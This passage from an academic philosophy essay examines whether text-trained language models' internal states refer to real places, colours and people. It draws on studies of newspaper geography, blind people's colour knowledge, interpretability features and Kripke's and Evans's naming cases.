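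More text doesn't always produce a better map. In Louwerse and Zwaan's study, the *Los Angeles Times* gave the largest errors for cities in the West and the smallest for the Northeast and Midwest. A local paper has many reasons to mention nearby cities besides how close they are, and these may have obscured the distances. Averaging over many writers would not remove this effect if they all shared the same interest in those cities.

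Population is a clearer case of writing differing from the world. The *New York Times* sample mentioned Miami 488 times and San Antonio 127 times, although San Antonio had more than twice as many people within its city limits. The Memphis students guessed 1.2 million for Miami and 0.8 million for San Antonio. Across all 50 cities, their guesses correlated at 0.51 with the real populations but at nearly 0.7 with the number of mentions in each newspaper. The students may have been thinking of metropolitan areas, and Miami's is larger. If a model's internal states followed mentions in the same way, they would place Miami above San Antonio. Either order would be consistent with the text-only view, because the text includes both the mentions and the census figures.

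Researchers also tend to test models on the places that people describe most. Gurnee and Tegmark left out places whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. *GPSBench* (2026) uses a database that favours urban areas, and it samples cities by population. A model could therefore score well on both tests while representing most of the Earth's surface poorly.

### Capitals and outdated facts

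People often mistake a famous city for the capital. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to name the capitals of countries and US states. The researchers sorted the replies into correct answers, such as Harrisburg for Pennsylvania, and "intuitive" ones, such as Philadelphia. A model whose states depended only on how often names occur together would favour Philadelphia. A model should favour Harrisburg if the world's structure passes through text, or if training rewards correct answers.

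Large models generally give the right capital. As with Canberra, the text-only view can also explain this, because writers nearly always name the right city. But anyone who holds that view then has to specify which people the model matches, because what people write about capitals is more accurate than what they say when asked without warning, and a model can't match both.

Facts that have changed, as in Williams's story of Poland's moved capital, better distinguish a model that follows text from one that follows the world. In a real case, Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, after books had named Bujumbura for decades. A model trained on text from before and after the move would still answer Bujumbura if it followed the most common statement. A model that represented the order of events should answer Gitega, even if most of its sources named Bujumbura. If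 content depends on use, preference training could also lead a model to answer Gitega, provided that the raters knew about the move. Those who think that reference is inherited would say that both models were talking about Burundi.

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* comes close to testing what a model follows when descriptions and the world differ. It compares each model's performance on journeys recorded before and after its training data ended, and finds no significant difference. This is some evidence that the models had not merely memorised the journeys. But roads rarely change, so a model with an outdated map would do almost as well on the later journeys. A direct test would need to use only places that had changed, and vary how many training documents reported the change.

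### Middle-earth

J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth has cities and a printed map, but nobody can visit it. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) counted how often its cities occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and the counts predicted the cities' positions on the map. In a second study, some people read Tolkien's texts and others memorised the map, and both groups placed the cities in similar positions. The counts predicted the readers' placements better than the map group's.

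The text-only view explains this easily, since the text was enough to produce the geometry and there was no land to describe. Someone who thinks the world's structure passes through text can reply that Tolkien used maps while writing and fitted his characters' journeys to them, so the words still reflect a structure outside the sentences. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument from the months. If a drawing can produce the same kind of regularity, finding it in text about real places shows only that the writers kept to a consistent arrangement. We need other evidence that it matches the land.

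Fiction is less of a problem for the other views. A structural realist would say that the model knows the relations on Tolkien's map, and that nothing on Earth has to stand in those relations. On the view that content depends on use, a model succeeds in answering questions about the story by agreeing with the books, so the text and the facts can't diverge. If reference is inherited, the chain of reference for "Rivendell" leads back to Tolkien's writing and the one for "Reno" leads back to a town, no matter how similar the model's internal geometries for the two names are.

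Probes could help show whether language models internally separate invented places from real ones. Researchers could train a probe on the coordinates of real towns and then apply it to Hobbiton, the hobbits' village. Many web pages mention Hobbiton alongside New Zealand, where the film set is now a tourist attraction. If the probe placed the village there, its output would probably reflect which places are mentioned alongside the name, and researchers would have reason to check how often the same happens with real towns.

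## People who know colour only from descriptions

People who have been blind from birth know the colours of things from what other people have written or said. On this subject, they are the closest human parallel to a text-trained model. John Locke expected them to learn very little. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts his view that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think "yellow" described how marigolds feel.

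### Ranking colours by name

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Some participants had normal vision, some had one of three types of colour blindness, and some had never been able to see. A scaling program turned each person's ranking into a map. For everyone with any colour vision, including the colour-blind, the names formed Newton's colour circle, which runs through the spectrum from red to violet and back to red.

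When participants ranked actual colours instead of names, people with normal vision produced the same circle. The colour-blind participants' circle collapsed, leaving red and green close together. The colour-blind participants had therefore learned relations among colours that they could not see, presumably from people who could.

The totally blind participants did less well. Their rankings all fell outside the range for people with normal vision, though some resembled those of colour-blind participants. A rod monochromat, who could see but not distinguish hues, came close to the normal circle. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone who has never seen a hue can learn much of the circle from language, and that lack of hue experience doesn't fully explain the blind participants' results.

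Other studies found a closer match. In 1978 Gloria Marmor gave a similar set of colour-word pairs to 48 students, some of them blind from an early age. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, the early-blind group varied more and tended to swap gold with yellow and purple with violet, but their colour wheels otherwise closely resembled those of the sighted. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 work by Armin Saysani and colleagues as further evidence that blind and sighted adults largely agree about which colours are alike.

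Blind people also share some of sighted people's associations between colour and other qualities, such as pitch and weight. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match named colours with tones of different pitch. Blind people made much the same matches as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people, like sighted people, judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly. Blind people seem to acquire such associations through language, but in a weaker form.

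### Polar bears and bananas

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested whether people know what colour things are, which is different from knowing how colours are related. They studied 20 people blind from birth and two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. In the main task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The researchers also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in fewer words and agree on those words.

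| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is black.

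The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Most blind participants also said that a giraffe's shape differs most from the other two in a group of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich. The giraffe is the only one that isn't a bird, but most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference sometimes made blind participants more accurate than sighted ones. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, whereas most sighted participants said skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see.

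However, people don't always mention what they could easily describe. They seldom have a reason to say that polar bears are white, for example. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim and colleagues that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the blind participants did poorly on colour because sighted people seldom mention animals' colours, just as they seldom write about dogs' livers. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. They also could not rule out Locke's explanation, that blind people can use descriptions of shape because they have felt shapes, but have no similar experience to draw on for colour.

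In a second study, published in 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. They tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). According to Hauptman and colleagues, only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are. People can work this out from what stop signs are for, without knowing that they are red.

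Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes but different purposes, and bright colours suited the purpose of only one object in each pair. One pair was a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for objects like the book of fairy tales. A blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant remembered the books at home.

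The difference in the number of colours within each pair was the more revealing measure. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's at 0.60 but with sighted people's at only 0.23, which could be due to chance. Blind and sighted people's differences correlated at 0.51. This is some evidence that learning about appearance without sight affects people and models in recognisably similar ways. However, it comes from only 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas other researchers count it among the models that also learned from images.

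Models can name the colours of more things than blind people can. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 readily gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. These facts are in print, but a person would have to read an enormous amount to come across them all. Writers mention a colour more often when it is unusual, so smaller models call bananas green, a mistake blind people don't make.

### Two codes for one fact

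The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and colleagues propose that the human brain stores knowledge in two codes, one derived from the senses and the other from language (Bi 2021, *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*). A sighted person would store the fact that roses are red in both, once from seeing roses and once from hearing about them. If they are right, the gap between sighted people and a text-trained model is narrower than it seems, because some of what sighted people know about colour also comes from language.

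The main evidence comes from *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020), which compared brain activity related to object colours in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early life. Some regions represented knowledge of object colours only in the sighted. One region, in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, represented it in both groups, so the representation there cannot depend on having seen colours.

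The form of the language-derived code is less clear. In an account from Harvard (2019), the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza said that in people born blind, responses to "red" occurred in the same areas as responses to "justice", which suggests that red is simply an abstract idea for them. But *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes brain responses in blind adults that differ between "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, "freedom", which nobody can perceive, and "rain", which they can feel and hear. These findings need not conflict, because two words can activate the same region in different patterns.

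The two codes may also be less separate than the name implies. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports that macaques represent the typical colours of objects despite having no developed language system. Yet *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) argues that the human visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to represent such knowledge. Both could be true if human vision has come to rely on language in a way macaque vision does not. A text-trained model would then resemble one part of a system whose parts normally work together.

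### Comparing models with people

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli, then compared the ratings with human data. The best model's correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

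The models' judgements of pitch even formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together, as they do for Western listeners. But the models were given information that blind people in the colour studies were not. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples and specified colours by their hex codes, which contain information about the colours.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider vocabulary. Four models rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, did not concern a particular sense or action. Six measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with parts of the body, such as the hands. For each scale, the researchers checked whether a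 model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another.

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, were trained only on text. GPT-3.5 reached the human standard on four of the seven general scales and PaLM on two, but neither reached it on any of the eleven scales for senses and actions. GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues treat as trained on images as well as text, reached it on all seven general scales, four of the six for senses and two of the five for actions. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. However, Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch, which a model can learn little about from images. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of images.

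At first the models responded with objections that they had no bodies, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The reworded question tests knowledge of human experience, which a blind person can also have. Someone who has never seen a sunset may know that other people experience sunsets mainly by sight.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that some of the gap comes from models' training data and how researchers question them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and the body. On a test set of 1,572 words, the rank correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. Training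 in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

Wu and colleagues describe the result as a more embodied, grounded representation. But the extra training gave the model only more reports from people who had sensations, not the sensations themselves. The experiment is better evidence that people's reports can supply much of what was missing, at least as these ratings measure it, if somebody asks the right questions.

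Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that models may have such knowledge without using it. They asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, sensations and word associations. No model's pattern correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, while groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. When the researchers asked models to rate directly how words relate to colour, touch, emotion and other dimensions, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people.

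*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. This difference matters on the view that a correspondence represents only what a system uses it for. A match that appears only when a researcher asks about colour may play little part in how a person or a model thinks about fruit.

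### The parity argument

Blind people's knowledge of colour provides an argument against anyone who thinks a model cannot represent red because it has never seen red:

1. People blind from birth can think about red, and their word "red" refers to red.
2. They have never seen red. They rely on relations among colours that they learned from others, and on deference to sighted speakers.
3. So seeing red is not necessary for thinking about it or referring to it.

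Lack of sight alone therefore cannot prevent a text-trained model from doing either. The first premise is hard to deny. Blind people may not know what red looks like, but when they ask whether a shirt is red, they are asking about its colour, not the word. The argument seems sound, and it removes one common reason for dismissing language models. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* similarly concludes that a lack of grounding does not automatically disqualify them as models of the mind.

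Its conclusion is narrow, though. *Language writ large* objects that blind people lack only part of the sensory and bodily experience that connects people's words with things, while language models lack all of it. What people can learn without one sense doesn't show what a system could learn without any. Extending the argument to such a system requires an imaginary case, like that of Izzy in the sensory deprivation chamber.

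It is harder to say what the other senses contribute to thinking about colour. Hauptman and colleagues point out that colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, so a blind person cannot feel that a tomato is red. But a blind person who can hear knows from experience how sensations differ by degrees, and one who has felt the heat of a fire can connect that feeling with the statement that red is a hot colour. *Making sense of sensory language*, a review of research on people born deaf or blind, attributes their knowledge of the missing sense to language, experience with other senses and social abilities. Shepard and Cooper thought that innate structure might also play a part, and a language model does not inherit the structure of a human brain.

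Direct contact with coloured objects matters less than one might expect. A blind person holding a banana can learn from somebody else that it is yellow. Touch identifies the object being described but reveals nothing about its colour. Nobody can touch a rainbow, so a blind person has no more direct contact with one than a model has, but can still wonder whether there is one outside.

Blind people have another advantage because they act on their beliefs about colour and face the consequences. A blind person who picks a shirt to go with a pair of trousers may hear from a friend that the two clash, and can change it. A model that only predicts text takes no such actions, although preference training gives its answers consequences of a sort.

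The most important difference between blind people and language models is probably the intention to speak as others do. Kim and colleagues describe Kelli, a blind four-year-old in a study by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, who understood that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She could therefore use "red" to mean the property that other people see. Models also produce sentences stating these facts about colour, but Koch disagrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about whether anything in the models amounts to an intention to speak as others do.

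Blind people's mistakes suggest that this intention does more than structure to connect their words with colours. A blind person who swaps gold with yellow, or doesn't know that bananas are yellow, still means yellow by "yellow", just as Burge's patient still means arthritis by "arthritis" despite being wrong about the disease. GPT-4 can correctly name the colours of more animals than most blind people can, but if reference requires this intention, naming more colours correctly can't make up for lacking it.

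## Whether inherited reference can complete what structure leaves open

A blind person who means yellow by "yellow" relies on two things: what other people have said about how colours are related, and the connection between the word and the colour that those people's use keeps up. A language model might rely on the same two things. In steps, the proposal is:

1. Structure alone leaves open which things stand in the relations, as Newman's objection showed.
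2. The history of a name picks out one thing.
3. A model produces its vector for Lisbon on reading the name "Lisbon", so the points in its geometry come with names already attached.
4. The names therefore determine which things the points are about, and the geometry determines how the model represents those things as related.

If the cities' points form a symmetrical line, for example, we can't work out from the distances alone whether the first point is Lisbon or Athens. But if the model produces that point on reading "Lisbon", and "Lisbon" refers to the city, we don't need the distances to match the point to the city. A program that aligns unlabelled photographs with unlabelled words doesn't have this link, so its failure on medical scans does not count against the proposal.

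Lyre (2024) defends a similar combination in *Understanding AI*. Lyre compares all text, taken together, to a huge mirror of the world, from which models extract structure. The causal chain between model and world runs through human language instead of perception, so Lyre calls the grounding indirect.

A defender of the text-only view will reply that a name attached to a point in a model's geometry is only more text. The second step depends on answering this objection, so every doubt about whether models' words refer is also a doubt about the proposal. The fourth step raises another doubt because it extends theories of naming from words to points.

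### Søgaard and Butlin

Søgaard compares five standard positions on meaning in language models and proposes a sixth, in which a model gets reference from both its internal structure and its external history. On this view, internal models most naturally fix the reference of some concepts, such as colours, while communicative chains fix the reference of others, such as proper names.

Søgaard argues that relying on causal chains alone is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would still be causally connected to its training text. Søgaard also imagines two models that learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door", but start from different random weights. Both predict "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their external histories are the same, yet the first seems to understand the sentence better. This is a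 good reason to think that understanding requires internal structure, but a weaker reason to think that reference does, since someone with very confused ideas about doors can still talk about them.

Søgaard explains some kinds of concept by structure and others by inherited reference, whereas the four-step proposal uses both to explain each concept. The four-step proposal seems better. A perfectly regular circle of hues would leave open which point was red, so colours can also need names to settle the match. Similarly, a chain that ties "Lisbon" to the city does not determine where the model represents the city as being.

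Patrick Butlin's 2021 account of how machines could share people's concepts helps with the step from words to internal states. Butlin draws on social externalism, the view that a concept can get its content from the word a thinker associates with it. A medical chatbot has never had a headache, but it could have the concept if it used "headache" as patients and doctors do. One way to share a concept is to defer to other people, which Butlin explains as being disposed to accept correction. If the chatbot calls a felt-pen mark a tattoo and the patient corrects it, the chatbot should stop applying both the word and the concept to such marks.

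Butlin denied that this could work for models trained only to continue text, because their function concerns only text. Søgaard replied that such models meet the same standard if we count authors as experts, since training corrects a model whenever its use of a word departs from theirs. Either way, the account applies only if the model contains something we can identify as its concept of a headache.

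### From words to features

Interpretability researchers look inside models for features, which are units or directions in their activity that respond to something recognisable. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for single neurons that respond to particular people and places. It lists one for Paris and one for Texas, both in early layers. These look like good candidates for inheriting reference from a name, but the paper lists the same neuron for Japan as for the Empire of Japan. It also lists a single neuron for "Georgia", which is the name of a country and a US state.

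Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a chain can keep a word connected to its bearer, but points out that this doesn't explain how a model selects the right bearer in context. "Paris" has one chain leading to the French capital and another to a town in Texas, and both pass through the same token. Shared names like this are common. In the database used by *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 8,745 of 51,249 place names (about 17 per cent) belong to more than one place, and more than half of the US names recur within the United States.

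Context separates the two as the model processes a sentence. *Patchscopes* (2024) found that in names such as "the summer Olympics of 1996", the state at the end of the name takes in more of the earlier words from layer to layer. A late state may therefore be about one particular event that no single token names. The separation is often imperfect. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models' internal states distinguish things with similar names, such as San Diego and San Francisco. States from early layers gave the right answer about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model also made less consistent predictions about things that writers mention in many different ways.

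A rule for features therefore has to be stricter than "whatever the token refers to". A plausible one is that a feature inherits reference to a thing from a name if

1. writers' uses of the name for that thing shaped the feature during training,
2. the feature responds when a text uses the name for that thing, and mostly does not respond when a text uses it for something else, and
3. the model uses the feature to continue text about that thing.

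One can check the first condition by adapting a rough test that Lederman and Mahowald use for whole texts. They ask whether a model's output would have lacked some property if its training text had lacked it. The adapted test is whether a feature would have carried different information if writers had used the name for something else. If everyone had called Porto "Lisbon", the feature for "Lisbon" should have carried facts about Porto.

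Under this rule, an early neuron that responds equally to both places called Paris is at best about the name, while a later state that responds only to the Texan town can be about the town. The rule also allows a feature to inherit its reference from several expressions, so "Lisbon" and "the Portuguese capital" could both contribute to one state.

The reference of a direction for latitude is harder to explain, because the direction may not correspond to any word. Thousands of place names shape it, along with words such as "north", "tropical" and "snow", so it has no single name to inherit reference from. But it may be able to represent latitude without one. Once the states for Athens and Rome have inherited reference to those cities from their names, the direction can represent a relation between the cities if the model uses it to answer questions about which is further north.

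Qin and colleagues found a separation of roughly this kind in models that reason about relations described in a prompt. If *n* is a name and *s* is its role in the relations, the model's activity is approximately

**a**(*n*, *s*) ≈ φ_name(*n*) + φ_role(*s*).

Replacing one name with another therefore changes the activity in the same way whatever role the name has. To test this, the researchers recombined parts of the activity in a way that should make the model answer as if two names had swapped roles. The result supports the idea that identity and structure contribute separately to one state. But the test concerned roles assigned in a prompt, and a model may store its long-term knowledge of geography differently.

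### When the name and the pattern disagree

Kripke's story about Gödel provides a test. Suppose every text in a model's training data credits Gödel with a theorem that Schmidt proved, and says little else about either man. The chain for "Gödel" leads to Gödel, but the description fits Schmidt. The five main views and the combined one give different accounts of the model's state for "Gödel".

| View | What the state is about | Is it accurate? |
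|---|---|---|
| The world's structure passes through text | Schmidt, who fits the pattern | Yes |
| The model represents only descriptions | What writers say about "Gödel" | Yes |
| Text gives knowledge of relations only | Somebody's having proved the theorem | Yes |
| Reference passes down chains of users | No verdict on the state, but the word refers to Gödel | The model's sentence is false |
| Content depends on use | Probably the text or the raters' beliefs, since matching them brought success | Yes |
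| Names and structure combined | Gödel | No |

The combined view gives the most natural answer, that the model is wrong about Gödel, because the name determines whom the state is about whether or not the pattern fits him. If a state were always about whatever fits it best, it would be much harder for the model to be wrong.

Names and structural matching pick out different people less often than the story of Gödel and Schmidt suggests. Writers also report that Gödel was born in Brünn and worked in Princeton. If fifty relations fit Gödel and only the theorem fits Schmidt, structural matching will also pick out Gödel. The two methods can pick out different people when someone is known for one thing, such as Euclid, about whom writers know almost nothing except that he wrote the *Elements*.

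A question may describe a person without naming anyone, as in "Where was the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic born?" *Before the Word* (2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the unnamed person or thing in such questions in early layers and carry out the second step later. In the imagined case, the description is true of Schmidt, but it would probably activate the same feature as the name "Gödel", which is a complication that Kripke's speakers did not raise.

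It seems better to say that the model has mistaken one man for the other than that the feature is about both. A person who reads the question and thinks of Gödel makes the same mistake. The model's response to correction could support this reading. If further training on news of the fraud removes the theorem from the feature but leaves Gödel's birthplace, the model has been treating the theorem as a claim about Gödel. If it removes the birthplace instead, the description mattered more.

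### Madagascar

In the Gödel story the name keeps its bearer despite a false description, but Evans's example of Madagascar shows that a false description can also help give a name a new bearer. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) presents a slightly simplified version, in which Marco Polo mistook the part of the African mainland called Madagascar for an island, and European mapmakers then drew a large island with that name off the coast. Around 1500, storms drove the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias to a real island that seemed to match the map, and his crew called it Madagascar, though in fact they first called it Saint Lawrence. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) dates the decisive shift in reference to the sixteenth century.

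Suppose one model is trained on European books written before 1450 and another on books written up to 1700. Both might represent Madagascar as a large island east of Africa. The combined view implies that the earlier model is wrong about part of the mainland and that the later one is right about the island. If structure alone determined reference, both representations would be about the island if it fits them best, even though nobody who contributed to the earlier books had connected the name with it.

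The case also makes the division between the second step and the fourth less clear. Sailors attached the name to the island partly because the island fitted the description on their maps, so structure helped to determine what the name refers to. A defender can accept this, since the description worked through people who reached the island and then used the name for it. A text-trained model could repeat Polo's mistake, and it can follow a change in what a name refers to once writers have made it, but it could not do what Dias did because it has never directly encountered an island to which it could apply the name.

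Philosophers disagree about when such a change takes effect. Michael Devitt argued that it happens gradually, as uses prompted by seeing the island come to outweigh the older ones. Michaelson objects that this requires a complicated scheme for weighing uses, and proposes instead that a mistaken use can turn out to have been a baptism if a lasting practice grows from it. Such weighing is hard to avoid with language models, because training gives more influence to more frequent uses. A model trained on books from every century would probably associate the name with the island simply because most of the books are recent.

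### Deference without an intention

In Michaelson's account, Polo and the sailors meant to use the name as others did. Sainsbury (2025) says in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that such deferential intentions hold a naming practice together. People who defer refer to the same thing as others, without having to accept their opinions about it. A feature can't intend anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference can replace the missing intention.

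The objection is stronger for internal states than for words. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that words can get meaning from the language they belong to, regardless of what their producer believes or intends. But features do not belong to a public language. Evans thought that a person could use a name to refer to someone without being able to think about them. If a stranger in a pub hears people discussing a certain Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?", Evans thinks the question may be about Louis XIII even though the stranger can't yet think about him. Sainsbury disagrees, arguing that intentionally using a name to refer to someone is already a way of thinking about them. This argument doesn't apply to a model without intentions.

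The best reply builds on the idea that a model's design can take the place of the intention. Koch defends this idea in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, arguing that people need the intention because they, unlike a model, are free to abandon the old use of a name. The reply can be extended to features. Nobody requires the cells in a person's brain that respond to "Gödel" to intend anything. If an intention is necessary, it belongs to the whole person, and the cells need a suitable role in a person who defers to others' use of the name. A feature would similarly need a role in a model whose use of the name stays in line with people's and changes when theirs does.

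Sainsbury's distinction between reference and opinion still poses a problem. Training on prediction rewards a model for reproducing writers' opinions, including false ones, but doesn't separately reward it for keeping track of whom they mean. The difference shows when opinions change. If historians discovered the fraud, they would still call Gödel "Gödel" but deny that he proved the theorem. A model that made the same change would have kept the reference and given up the opinion. The reply is therefore reasonable for models that developers keep training or that accept corrections in conversation, but less convincing for a model whose weights are fixed and that ignores what users tell it.

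Some externalists would say that the search for suitable features is unnecessary. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever say that on Kripke's view, examining a system's internal computations to find out what a symbol refers to is "wrong-headed through and through". These externalists may be right about words, but a theory that leaves out a model's internal computations can't explain why the model places Lisbon west of Madrid, or what would make that arrangement a mistake.

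### Evidence for the combined view

Researchers could test the combined view by training a model on invented biographies that all credit one scientist with another's discovery, and then on a few documents that correct the error. The combined view predicts that the model will keep the first scientist's name, birthplace and teachers together and move the discovery and its consequences, such as who deserved the prize, to the second. If the model instead began to use the first scientist's name for whoever made the discovery, the pattern would be contributing more to reference than the name. The chain view alone makes no prediction about how the model's internal states will change.

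Another test would introduce new names. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on seven geometric tasks about cities that have only code names, such as c_865. It then adds cities in an invented Atlantis, with further training that includes 100,000 examples of one task involving them. If a model learned only a new city's distances and could then give compass directions to it, the code name would have picked out a city, and the model's existing map would have supplied relations that nobody had stated. Researchers could then give two cities the same code name, as with Paris, and check whether the model uses the surrounding text to tell them apart.

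These tests would show whether names and structure work together inside a model, but a text-only critic could accept every result. To support the historical part, researchers would have to connect a feature to the uses of a name that produced it, but current methods for estimating how much each training example influenced a model are unreliable. Søgaard cites a study in which such estimates correlated at only 2 to 4 per cent between two models trained the same way from different random initial weights.

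Controlled training would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask people to explore two real towns and write about them under invented names, then train one model on the reports and a second on the same reports with the names exchanged. If the feature for each name encoded facts about whichever town the writers had used it for, their use of the name would have shaped the feature, as the first condition of the rule requires. The critic could still say that the feature is about the reports. But the reports would differ because the writers had visited different towns, and the combined view would explain both what the feature contains and which town it must match to be accurate.
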